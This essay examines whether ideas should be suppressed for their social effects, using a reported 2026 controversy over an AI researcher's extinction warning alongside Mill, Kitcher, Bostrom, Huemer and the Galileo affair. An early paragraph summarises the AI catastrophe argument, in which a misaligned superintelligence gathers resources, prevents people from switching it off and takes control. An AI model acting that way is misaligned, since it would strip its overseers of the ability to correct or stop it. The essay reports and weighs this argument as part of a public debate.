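# Suppressing ideas for their social consequences: the historical record and the debate over AI risk

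## What it means to oppose an idea for its effects

People may oppose an idea because they think it is false or because they fear what would happen if others believed it. Out of fear of the effects, churches have forbidden books, governments have jailed pamphleteers, and scientists have withheld their own findings. The dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, which reached a mass audience in September 2026, also involves such fears.

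On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", but his criticism was narrower than that phrase suggests. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but worried about what racing would lead it to do later.

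The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Colleagues then agreed with them, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable" (Ball, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction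 warning*). Within a week, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the industry to slow down, and President Trump had rejected the request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

The argument for AI catastrophe behind these warnings is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that exceed human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend, or to check which goals it has. Almost any unintended goal would give it reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, and a system more capable than humanity might succeed. Humanity could then die out or permanently lose control of its future. Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

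Critics attack different steps of the catastrophe argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) granted, for argument's sake, that AI would be superintelligent and want to take over, but still found no sophisticated account of how this would lead to the death of the entire species. His objection applies more to extinction than to loss of control. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) expected an AI that powerful to be intelligent enough to value humanity, and expected other AIs to help defend people if it did not. The first expectation is shakier because it assumes that intelligence brings good values, which proponents of the catastrophe argument deny. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,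 has "zero concerns" about extinction.

### Three objections

Those criticisms do not depend on how the warnings affect the people who hear them, but other replies were almost entirely about the warnings' effects. Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* of yet another doomsday post that leaves the public "feeling unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Marcus argued that a decade of talk of AI-caused extinction, or "Doomer" talk, had made the AI companies richer and more powerful because investors take it as a promise of enormous capability. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), a September column, took up the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that such claims may act as a smokescreen for fraud, deepfakes and other present dangers. Ball also objected that Hubinger's 10% figure seemed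 to come from nowhere.

Marcus and Ball each made two complaints, which need different evidence. Judging whether AI could kill everyone requires evidence about the machines, while judging whether saying so enriches OpenAI requires evidence about investors. The warning could enrich OpenAI even if it were entirely correct.

An idea can also do harm by telling someone how to do damage. A working recipe for a nerve agent is an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Discussions of forbidden knowledge often fail to distinguish this from the harm done by belief. New Scientist's *Better open than closed* (2025), an editorial on suppressing science for its implications, drew on both Galileo's Sun-centred astronomy and the atomic bomb. But Galileo's opponents feared what ordinary Christians would conclude about scripture, whereas physicists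 who wanted to keep fission research secret feared what a few engineers in an enemy state could build. The difference matters for any attempt at control. Halving the audience for a belief halves the harm if that harm is proportional to the number of people who hold it, but halving the audience for a recipe may achieve nothing, because one capable reader is enough to do the damage.

An objection to an idea is consequence-based, rather than an objection to its truth, if it would still stand were the idea true. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of AI ending the world "not grounded in science". If the predictions were true, Huang's objection would fail. Forlini's would still stand, since people would have more cause for anxiety. Marcus's point about money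 would be stronger, because the warnings would be drawing investment to companies building machines that could kill everyone.

Ball's complaint about a smokescreen is a harder case. Legislators have limited time, so attending to extinction would take time away from fraud whether or not the danger is real. But if the risk of extinction were anything like 10% in a decade, few people would call that attention a distraction. The complaint therefore depends more than it first appears to on the warning being false, and a reader who is unsure about the warning should be about as unsure about the complaint.

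An objection can pass this test and still be outweighed. A fire alarm frightens people in a burning building, and the fright is a real harm, but nobody would disconnect the alarm to prevent it. The test also applies to objections to criticism. Someone who wishes Marcus had kept quiet because readers might grow complacent about AI is objecting to the effects of his criticism, and has given no reason to think he is wrong.

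Many of the September replies concerned motive rather than truth or effects. Critics suggested that the leading companies profit from public alarm, which excites investors and invites regulation too expensive for smaller rivals, according to Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Musk spoke of a "psy op". Coxon answered that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. Such facts matter a good deal to Coxon's report that people inside the companies are afraid, because it rests on testimony, but much less to the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, which outsiders can examine for themselves.

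### From legal bans to self-censorship

A person can think an idea is harmful without wanting it silenced. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to say what the public should do, which Coxon could obviously fix by saying more. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the security experts wanted tighter oversight instead of panic.

People who want to limit an idea's spread can try to do so in many ways. A state can ban a book and punish its printer. An employer can dismiss the person who voices the idea, and a publisher can turn the manuscript down. An internet platform can delete an account or show its posts to fewer people. Colleagues can urge discretion, and opponents can use ridicule. The person with the idea can also decide to say nothing, even if no one else does anything.

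Suppression is any deliberate effort to stop an idea being published, found or voiced, including dismissals and account removals as well as legal bans. Dampening reduces an idea's reach or standing without banning it. Most of the hostile response to Coxon was dampening, which gave people reasons to disregard him without stopping anyone from reading his posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", and that the White House adviser David Sacks described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Marcus rejects Coxon's conclusion, but he objected to false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and to a thread that cast Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

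Refutation offers evidence or argument that an idea is false, which the audience can weigh. It may reduce an idea's following far more than a ban would, and it can do so in any tone. Marcus is scornful about "Doomers", but he asks for a plausible route from superintelligence to extinction, which a defender of the argument can try to provide. Calling the argument a "hoax" gives no reason that a defender could answer. A single article can both refute an idea and dismiss it without argument, so a fair reader has to judge it sentence by sentence. Huang rejected the prediction while praising Coxon's "great courage" in making it, although days earlier he had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was a good way to create demand.

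Self-censorship, withholding one's own view or finding for fear of its effects or of punishment, is the hardest of these to study because it leaves so little evidence. In a thread partly reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Neither example shows that anyone made a threat. People may soften what they say because they fear looking foolish or because they think alarming the public would have bad effects, and the two motives look alike from outside.

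People may also be tempted to do the opposite and amplify an idea, spreading it more widely or forcefully than its evidence alone would support because they hope for certain effects. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, accused Coxon's allies of this, pointing to the accounts that had promoted the thread in its first minutes. But quick sharing by people who already agree is weak evidence of a plan, since they would have shared it anyway.

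### Five questions

Arguments about whether to silence an idea tend to reach for a favourite precedent, usually Galileo or the bomb. Five questions make it possible to compare one precedent with another:

1. What harm did people fear from the idea?
2. Was the idea true?
3. Did the feared harm come?
4. Did suppression reduce the idea's spread?
5. What else did suppression cost?

Opponents of the same idea often fear different effects, so each fear needs to be stated precisely. Forlini feared anxiety, Marcus feared a concentration of corporate power, and Trump argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. A survey of public mood could provide evidence about the first concern but not the other two.

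An idea can be true and still do harm, or false and harmless, so its truth has to be judged separately from its effects. The historical record is also skewed, because people celebrate suppressed thinkers who turned out to be right, but when a ban extinguishes a false idea, no one is left to write its history. A collection of famous cases will therefore make censors look more foolish than they were on average. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is not yet known, so a case for or against silence about the risk can't depend on the answer.

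It is hard to establish whether the predicted harm occurred. If an idea is suppressed and nothing bad follows, the suppression may have worked or the idea may have been harmless. The most informative cases are those in which the idea spread anyway, because people could see what happened when it was believed. Even then, the harm may have had another cause.

For the fourth question the useful quantity is the prevention rate, the share of an idea's spread that suppression stops:

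prevention rate = 1 − (actual spread ÷ spread without suppression)

If a book would have had 1,000 readers without a ban but has 700 with one, the rate is 30%. If the ban makes the book notorious and it gets 1,300 readers, the rate is −30%, which is called backfire or the Streisand effect.

Nobody can observe how far a suppressed idea would have spread otherwise, and Lichtenberg's figures show how wrong a guess can be. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. If someone had tried to suppress Sharma's post, its lower figure would have looked like the result of successful censorship. Lichtenberg attributes the reach of Coxon's post partly to public anger at data centres, which had primed the audience by September,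 and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. Cascades spread both true and false claims, so a claim's reach doesn't show whether it is true. A credible estimate of what suppression prevented requires a comparison group of similar ideas that no one suppressed.

View counts are also a poor measure of belief. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated 9 September, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents said it was at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a think tank has criticised its questions on AI.

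The last question covers harms such as people being punished, discoveries being lost, errors going uncorrected because critics are silent, and distrust of whoever silenced them. These harms can occur even when the ban fails completely.

A rough inequality ties the answers together. Let *p* be the prevention rate, *H* the harm the idea would do if it spread freely, *B* the good it would do, and *C* the other costs of suppression. Suppression is worth it only if

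*p* × (*H* − *B*) > *C*

The formula assumes that harm and good rise in proportion to the idea's spread, so it suits beliefs better than recipes. For a harmful idea, where *H* is larger than *B*, a negative *p* means suppression adds to the harm it was meant to prevent. For a true warning that people could act on, *B* may be far larger than *H*, in which case more effective suppression produces a worse result.

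## Philosophical arguments for and against judging ideas by their effects

Weighing an idea's likely harm against its likely good requires estimating both. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody is entitled to act on such an estimate by silencing those who dispute it. Later writers on both sides of the debate have claimed his support, including one who thinks scientists should leave certain questions alone.

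### Usefulness as a matter of opinion

Mill begins with censors who think an idea is false. They may be right, but by refusing the idea a hearing, they decide the question for everyone else and treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility. Many of his contemporaries thought they could avoid the charge by defending certain beliefs as indispensable to society, whether or not they were true. A government could then protect religion because it thought religion kept order, without claiming to be infallible about theology.

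He answers them in four steps:

1. Whether a belief is useful is itself an opinion, as open to dispute as the belief.
2. A censor who bans an idea as harmful therefore needs to be infallible about harm, just as one who bans it as false needs to be infallible about truth, unless the idea's defenders get a full chance to reply.
3. Defenders who may argue that the idea is harmless, but not that it is true, do not have a full chance, because an idea's truth is part of its usefulness.
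4. The censor has therefore assumed infallibility about effects instead of truth.

Mill supports the third step by citing the opinion of "the best men" that no false belief can be really useful. That is too strong, since a patient who overestimates her chances may sleep better for it. But the step needs only the weaker claim that an idea's truth affects how much good it does. Suppose farmers object to a warning that the dam upstream is about to fail, because evacuating would ruin their harvest. They are objecting to the warning's effects, and the harvest would be ruined whether or not the warning is true. But they still can't tell whether the warning does more harm than good without considering whether the dam is about to fail.

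Mill's main example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians. Marcus did not believe their theology, but he persecuted them because he thought reverence for the old gods held society together and saw nothing that could replace it. Mill considers him one of the wisest and gentlest rulers in history, but badly wrong about the effects Christianity would have. The example shows that a conscientious ruler can misjudge an idea's effects, but not how often this happens.

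One objection to Mill's argument is that governments impose taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should not need certainty before banning a dangerous doctrine. Mill replies that people may act on an opinion because it has survived open criticism, and that a ban prevents such criticism. People harmed by a misjudged tax can still complain about it, whereas mistakenly banning a heresy silences those most likely to point out the mistake.

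Mill does not rule out all action based on probable harm, or all penalties for speech. In 1858 the British government prosecuted people for circulating the doctrine that killing a tyrant is lawful. Mill held that anyone should be free to profess the doctrine. He would allow punishment for instigating a specific killing, but only if an overt act followed and there was "at least a probable connection" between the instigation and the act. Under this standard, the connection does not have to be certain, but the government can punish the speaker only after the act.

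The infallibility argument is stronger against some bans than others. If a journal withholds a pathogen's genetic sequence, anyone can still argue that withholding sequences is foolish. But a state that bans atheism also removes most of the evidence about whether atheism does harm, because no open atheists are left to observe. A censor might reasonably be 90% sure of the harm beforehand, but the ban makes it hard to find out if the censor was wrong. Read this way, the argument gives a strong reason against suppression, but one that other considerations can outweigh. Mill went further and called the power to coerce opinion illegitimate whoever holds it, but the infallibility argument alone does not establish that.

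Mill rejects the argument that censorship does little harm because true ideas win in the end. He attributes to Samuel Johnson the view that persecution is an ordeal that truth always survives, and calls this a pleasant falsehood. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and rulers put it down each time. They later rooted Protestantism out of Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. Mill thought the one advantage of a true idea is that people in later ages may rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when it can survive.

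Mill overstates his case when he says that persecution always succeeded except where the heretics were too strong to persecute effectively, which is close to true by definition. He also lists cases where persecution succeeded without estimating how often it does. But he grants that penalties can stop error as well as truth, which is important because it means his case for liberty does not depend on bans failing. Some suppressed truths are also easier to rediscover than others. Anyone with a telescope can find the moons of Jupiter again, but if the only witness to a conversation stays silent, nobody can rediscover what was said. Much of what insiders report about AI companies is testimony of that kind.

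### When harm is likely

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, shares Mill's aims but denies that open debate always serves them. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he considers research into whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to some desirable role. Their society has officially abandoned that belief, but traces of it remain. He argues that scientists should not pursue the research if five conditions hold:

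- (a) Evidence that appears to favour the old belief would revive it, while evidence against it would barely reduce what remains.
- (b) A revival would make the group's lives worse, through lost social aid and open contempt, and the research offers them no notable improvement otherwise.
- (c) People tend to think the belief has more support than reliable methods would give it.
- (d) The evidence will probably be indecisive, justifying a probability of about 0.5.
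- (e) The bias is so strong that most people will treat this 0.5 as close to 1.

Such research would probably harm the disadvantaged group and offers it no benefit. Kitcher concludes that it is wrong to impose this risk on people who are already worse off than others. He suspects that the conditions are met by some research on sex and race in behavioural genetics and in human sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by evolution. He admits that establishing (a) and (b) would take detailed sociological work. For the other three conditions, he relies on a history beginning with nineteenth-century skull measurement, in which claims of natural inequality repeatedly won wide acceptance until critics exposed their flaws.

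Kitcher says the same reasoning would not have stopped Galileo, because Galileo contradicted what nearly everyone believed and the bias ran against him. A scientist who reports racial differences in intelligence, he argues, contradicts official opinion but tells many people what they already suspect in private.

Kitcher nonetheless opposes a ban. He thinks it would suggest that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and he expects that withdrawing public funds would do the same. He does not expect scientists to restrain themselves either, since those drawn to the subject will deny that the conditions hold. Mercer reports in *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences* that Kitcher said in a 1997 paper and a 2011 book that universities should actively discourage the research. That is hard to reconcile with his 2001 warning that any official intervention was likely to be counterproductive.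 *Risky Inquiry* argues that philosophical inquiry is also morally hazardous and needs its own ethics.

*Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012) describes several replies to Kitcher. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected that if conscientious researchers withdraw, they leave the field to people without their scruples. Kitcher answered that in some cases nobody would take up the abandoned work, and in others conscientious critics would expose its errors. James Brown and K. Brad Wray argued that members of a more diverse scientific community would catch one another's biases without any limit on inquiry.

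Eigi develops this last reply using the work of Helen Longino, who argues that a community produces knowledge only to the extent that it has public venues for criticism, shares standards for judging it, responds to it, and treats its members as intellectual equals. If a research programme ignores its critics, other scientists can refuse to accept its claims without anyone having to forbid the research. This is a good remedy for bias among scientists, but it does less about condition (e), which concerns the public. Kitcher observes that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the rebuttals.

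A deeper problem is that condition (d) is a forecast about research nobody has done yet. People who read the history of the field more favourably could dispute the forecast, but Kitcher regards their reading as an example of the bias he describes. If disagreement counts as evidence of bias, a critic can never show that the conditions fail. This looks very like the assumption of infallibility that Mill objected to.

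Kitcher worries mostly about people believing more than the evidence supports. Accurate information can also do harm, even when people fully understand it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues such risks. He calls the genetic sequence of a lethal virus a data hazard. An idea hazard doesn't require that much detail, because the idea of a fission bomb may be all a capable physicist needs. An attention hazard can involve facts already in print, because a defender who publicly discusses the worst vulnerabilities saves an attacker from having to search for them.

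Other hazards are closer to people's fears about beliefs. An ideological hazard arises when true information combines with someone's false beliefs. For example, a man who believes he must obey a scripture in everything may drink sea water after learning, correctly, that it tells him to. A norm hazard arises when information upsets expectations that people rely on. If citizens learn that corruption is common, honesty becomes a losing strategy, and more of them become corrupt. Bostrom defines information hazards as arising only from true information, so a false argument about AI catastrophe would not count, however much alarm it caused. He acknowledged that studying threats to humanity's survival might do more harm than good, though he hoped it would not.

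Standard decision theory puts a limit on such claims. A person who reasons correctly and acts alone can't expect to lose by learning something for free, because she can always do what she would have done anyway. In symbols, if *u* is her payoff, *a* her choice and *m* the new information,

E[max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *m*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*)

Information can be hazardous, then, only if some assumption behind this result fails. An enemy may gain from the information, the listener may reason badly, or people's plans may depend on what they expect of each other. These problems have different remedies. Keeping secrets from an enemy may be sensible, but a listener who reasons badly may need a fuller explanation. It also matters who is at risk. In one of Bostrom's examples, the person at risk is a criminal whose whereabouts the police learn.

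The label therefore doesn't settle whether to publish. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that a hazard is a risk of harm, which the benefits may exceed, and advises against applying the term to all biological research. Bostrom himself thinks the best response is often to do nothing, and that clumsy attempts at suppression often draw attention to what they conceal. He also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Even uncompromising openness can be defended by its effects. Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for it is a norm hazard, because convenient exceptions could erode fragile habits of telling the truth.

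### The costs of silence

The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *When to Suppress Speech* (2022), asks when private bodies such as employers and universities should silence people, and argues that those who suppress controversial political speech are usually wrong. He says controversy is a sign that people judge a subject unreliably, and that political beliefs are especially prone to bias. He adds that suppressors have almost never been the good side in history, citing the Nazis, the communists, Richard Nixon and the Church's treatment of Galileo.

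The historical part of this case is weak because it rests on famous examples, which are a skewed sample. The point about reliability is better, but it also counts against speakers, because if people are bad at judging a controversial subject, the person voicing an opinion on it is probably wrong too. Mill noticed an asymmetry that favours the speaker, which is that others can answer a mistaken speaker, but a mistaken suppressor has silenced the people who would answer.

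Huemer also thinks that suppression corrupts the institutions that practise it. People whose views a university excludes will stop trusting the university and get their information elsewhere, and both sides become more extreme. Dominant groups learn to exclude any idea they can't rebut. When the rules are vague, cautious people avoid whole subjects. He would still suppress lies about matters of fact, such as the QAnon story of a secret ring of satanic paedophiles, which is almost certainly false and adds nothing worth discussing. This exception is hard to apply because many people who repeat a lie believe it.

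Huemer recommends conversation even in response to ideas he considers completely unreasonable. He cites Daryl Davis, a black musician who says he directly persuaded 40 to 60 people to leave the Ku Klux Klan. Davis's success shows that such people can change their minds, but without a count of those he failed to persuade, it doesn't show how often they do.

Scholars can also protect themselves by keeping quiet about a single dangerous subject. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this the Kolmogorov option, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who said what the Soviet authorities wanted about politics, pursued the truth in everything else, and used his standing to protect other scientists. Scott Alexander's essay *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017) describes the damage this compromise does when the official falsehood seems harmless.

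Suppose that every government and university insists that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on the claim, but officials can't admit they are pretending, so they present it as an honest finding. A student who believes them and wants facts to fit together will work out that rain can't slow light enough for the claim to be true, and will write in to correct the error. The authorities then have to punish her. Schools that teach curiosity well produce the most offenders, so they lose their best staff. Careerists who defend the claim on camera get the senior posts. Opponents can also discredit any other belief that the offenders share.

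Alexander also gives a real example of such an innocent, Leonid Kantorovich, another Soviet mathematician, who wrote to Stalin's government to explain that it was planning the economy badly. Historians are surprised that he survived. On this view, keeping quiet does no harm only if everybody knows that everybody knows the orthodoxy is false, and by then it is hardly an orthodoxy. As a second best, Alexander recommends whisper networks, in which experienced scholars privately warn promising newcomers about what they can't say.

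A parable can show how damage might spread from a forbidden subject to others, but not how far it actually spreads. Kolmogorov did great mathematics under severe censorship, which suggests that the damage does not always reach every subject. A commenter under the essay, hnau, objected that real orthodoxies are harder to check than the order of thunder and lightning and exist for some better reason. That is a fair criticism of the example. A useful orthodoxy would still do the damage Alexander describes, but it would also have a benefit to weigh against that damage.

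If Coxon is right that AI executives sound sensible in the press but frightened in private, they have taken the Kolmogorov option. A researcher at an AI safety organisation who doubts the catastrophe argument but doesn't tell colleagues has done the same. In both cases, newcomers who take public statements at face value are misled about what informed people think.

Mill had made a similar point about social stigma, which he considered more effective than law in the England of his day. He thought it harmed the orthodox more than the heretics, because promising but timid people stop following any line of thought that might lead to an improper conclusion. Quillette's book extract *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021) builds on the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford to argue that everyone has a duty to speak their mind because shared knowledge is a common resource. Such a duty presumably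 has limits when speaking means prison or poverty. Mill excused people whose livelihood depends on the goodwill of others, but thought those with a secure income had little to fear except other people's bad opinion.

### Objections to effects in the middle of an argument

Even someone who accepts that effects matter may think that a dispute about facts is the wrong place to raise them. In *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019), the writer Jessica Taylor imagines a charity that claims to have saved 2,170 puppies from drowning for $1.2 million, or $553 each. One character, Carter, has talked to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Another, Quinn, replies that whether or not this is true, saying so is bad, because donors will give less and more puppies will drown.

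Carter tries to show that publishing the figure would do no harm, but that depends on whether the charity is any good, which depends on the figure. When Carter mentions the figure again, Quinn repeats the objection that saying it does harm. When Carter suggests that the charity has been dishonest, Quinn warns that such accusations will start a rhetorical war. Each time Carter tries to settle whether the criticism is harmful, Quinn objects that the attempt is itself harmful, and they never return to discussing the puppies.

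Taylor's characters finally agree that consequences should be considered in only two situations. A community may weigh them when it sets general rules, such as those protecting privacy, and individuals may weigh them when deciding whether to speak. Once a discussion is under way, nobody should answer a factual claim by pointing to the effects of stating it. Under this rule, it would be reasonable to consider Forlini's complaint that Coxon left readers anxious when advising people on how to issue warnings, but the complaint would not answer Coxon's claims about AI.

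Jeff Kaufman objected in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) that readers side with Carter too readily in the puppy charity example, because exposing an ineffective charity does good. He proposed a harder case, in which a small study of a new infant vaccine finds more autism among the treated children. The result may well be a fluke, and headlines about it could lower uptake of unrelated vaccines and lead to deaths from measles. Kaufman would have the researcher tell colleagues, regulators and funders, and avoid the mainstream press. A reply posted under Taylor's dialogue accepts such discretion, but insists that the researcher should let the result lower her own confidence that the vaccine is safe before she considers consequences.

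Kaufman's solution limits the audience but still lets the people best able to check the evidence see it, which avoids much of the damage Mill feared. It works less well when the public has to make the decision. Another commenter on the dialogue defended keeping public and private conversations separate because people need somewhere to think freely. The reply was that private thinking depends on public information, so if everyone slants what they say in public, people thinking in private will start from distorted facts.

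### An illustrative decision rule

The earlier inequality for when suppression is worth it treats an idea's harm and good as known quantities. A version for uncertain cases, meant only as an illustration, is

*e* × (*qH* − *pV*) > *C*

where *e* is the prevention rate and *p* now stands for the chance that the idea is true. The chance that its spread causes harm *H* is *q*, the value of acting on the idea if it is true is *V*, and the side costs are *C*.

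Let *q* be 0.1, *H* 100, *V* 60 and *C* 2, in any common unit. The expected harm is then 10, and the result depends on the other two quantities:

| Chance the idea is true (*p*) | Prevention rate (*e*) | *e*(*qH* − *pV*) | Greater than 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | No |
| 0.2 | 1 | −2 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.4 | No |
| 0.05 | −0.3 | −2.1 | No |

If the idea has a 20% chance of being true, its expected value is 12, which exceeds its expected harm, so a ban does net harm however much of the idea's spread it stops. At 5%, the expected value falls to 3. A ban that stops half the spread then does net good, but one that stops only a fifth, or that backfires, does not. Even a perfect ban does net good only if *p* is below about 0.13, so with these numbers a censor has to be roughly 87% sure that the idea is false. An estimate of the idea's effects alone is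 therefore not enough, much as Mill's third step implies.

Small errors in the estimates can reverse the answer. If the real chance of harm is 0.05 rather than 0.1, the third row falls from 3.5 to 1 and the ban does more harm than good. Surveys and experiments can test whether people tend to make that mistake. Discouraging an idea may also be justified when banning it is not. Urging discretion might stop only a fifth of the spread, but if its side effects do 0.5 of harm instead of 2, the gain of 1.4 still outweighs them.

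Most of Kitcher's position fits the rule. He thinks the research he describes has a high *q* and almost no *V*, and he opposes a ban because he expects *e* to be negative and *C* to be large. But his argument depends on who suffers, while the rule only adds up everyone's gains and losses. The rule also leaves out any right to speak or to hear, which people might have even when silence would do more good. Trust and precedent could in principle count as harmful side effects, but they are hard to measure in practice. An institution caught hiding one fact loses credibility on others, and the next people to use a power of suppression may have quite different ideas about harm.

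When the stakes are very large, small changes in probability can reverse the rule's result. If spreading a warning might cause a catastrophe and acting on it might prevent one, *H* and *V* could both be a million. With *q* at 0.002, *p* at 0.001 and *e* at 0.5, suppression gains 500 before side costs. If the two probabilities are swapped, it loses 500. Side costs of 2 are too small to change whether suppression gains or loses, and nobody can measure such chances to a tenth of a percentage point. Nor can they be dismissed as negligible, since Bostrom argues that threats to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even when they are very unlikely.

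Someone who is confident that AI is dangerous faces the same difficulty, because *V* depends on whether people would respond to the warning in a way that helps, and *q* depends on whether the warning would speed up the race it is meant to stop. Criticism of the warning is just as hard to assess. A slight chance that a sceptic makes governments fatally complacent could seem to justify silencing the sceptic, almost regardless of the harm this would do. The same reasoning could seem to justify spreading the criticism as widely as possible, since there is also a slight chance that the sceptic is right and that the proposed precautions would themselves be disastrous.

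## Case histories from religion and science

A single case can show what is possible and, where letters and minutes survive, what the people who wanted to suppress an idea feared. Famous cases are a skewed sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often censors are right.

### How remembered cases mislead

Invented numbers show how large the skew can be. Suppose that authorities have suppressed 1,000 ideas, 100 of them true, and that people remember half of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. They will remember 50 truths and 18 errors. Anyone who counts famous cases will conclude that the censors were silencing the truth about 74% of the time, although the real figure is 10%. If *t* is the share of suppressed ideas that are true, and *r* and *s* are the chances that people remember a true one and a false one, then the share of truths among remembered cases is

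*tr* ÷ (*tr* + (1 − *t*)*s*)

When *r* is many times larger than *s*, the result is high even if *t* is low.

Harmful ideas that someone successfully contained are even harder to count. A town council that quietly stops a rumour about poisoned wells may prevent a massacre, but it leaves historians almost no evidence. Truths that a censor suppressed completely are missing from the record too, unless somebody rediscovered them. Famous cases therefore also make censors look less effective than they were.

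*Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* discusses several people later remembered as martyrs of science whom the authorities punished mainly for other reasons. Michael Servetus made early discoveries about the circulation of the blood, but Geneva burned him for his views on the Trinity, so his execution should not be counted as an attempt to suppress a scientific truth. Giordano Bruno thought the stars were other suns, but the Church's main complaint was that he denied the divinity of Christ. The essay adds that this distinction protected nobody, since people curious enough to question accepted ideas about the stars tend to question scripture as well.

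The four cases below are well documented but not a representative sample, and they support different conclusions about suppressing ideas. Authorities suppressed three ideas that were true, while the fourth spread with the help of governments and universities and did enormous harm.

### Heliocentrism, 1615 to 1633

Nicolaus Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth circles the Sun, and Rome took no action against his book for seventy years. In 1615 Paolo Antonio Foscarini, who led the Carmelite friars of Calabria, published a defence of the theory that tried to reconcile it with the Bible. According to Arcangeli's *At the Roots of the 1616 Decree*, he was the first member of the Church hierarchy to take that position openly. Foscarini wrote to Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading Catholic controversialist of the day, who replied on 12 April in a letter now known as the *Letter on Galileo's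 Theories*.

Bellarmine began with the effects of claiming that the Earth moved. He approved of astronomers saying that a moving Earth accounted for the appearances better than the old system did, and saw "no danger in this". But he thought that saying the Earth really moved was "a very dangerous thing", because it would irritate the philosophers and theologians and injure the faith by making scripture false. He then cited the Council of Trent, which had forbidden anyone to interpret scripture against the common view of the Church Fathers, who had all taken the Sun's motion literally. He accepted that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth circled the Sun, the Church would have to admit that it had misunderstood the relevant passages, but he doubted that such a demonstration existed.

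That exception makes it hard to call Bellarmine's objection consequence-based, because the objection would no longer apply if somebody proved the theory. But his rule still barred astronomers from asserting a true theory that had not been proved, such as heliocentrism in 1615, although they could use it in calculations. Arcangeli points out that Tycho Brahe's rival system also fitted the observations, and that Galileo's favourite proof, from the tides, was wrong. Suspending judgement was therefore good science, but Bellarmine did not suspend it evenly. He let people assert that the Earth stood still, which nobody had demonstrated either.

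In February 1616 eleven consultants to the Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, assessed the theory. They took less than four days, according to *Galileo, for Copernicanism and for the Church*. In the translation on SHiPS's *Galileo Trial* page, they all judged the idea of a motionless Sun at the centre of the world "foolish and absurd in philosophy", which then included physics, and "formally heretical since it explicitly contradicts" scripture. *The Inquisition's Semicolon* (2014) shows that modern versions of this sentence differ in phrasing in ways that affect its meaning. If the clause about scripture explains both charges, the consultants may have had no scientific objection. If it explains only the heresy charge, they also thought the theory false as physics. A semicolon after "philosophy" favours the second reading.

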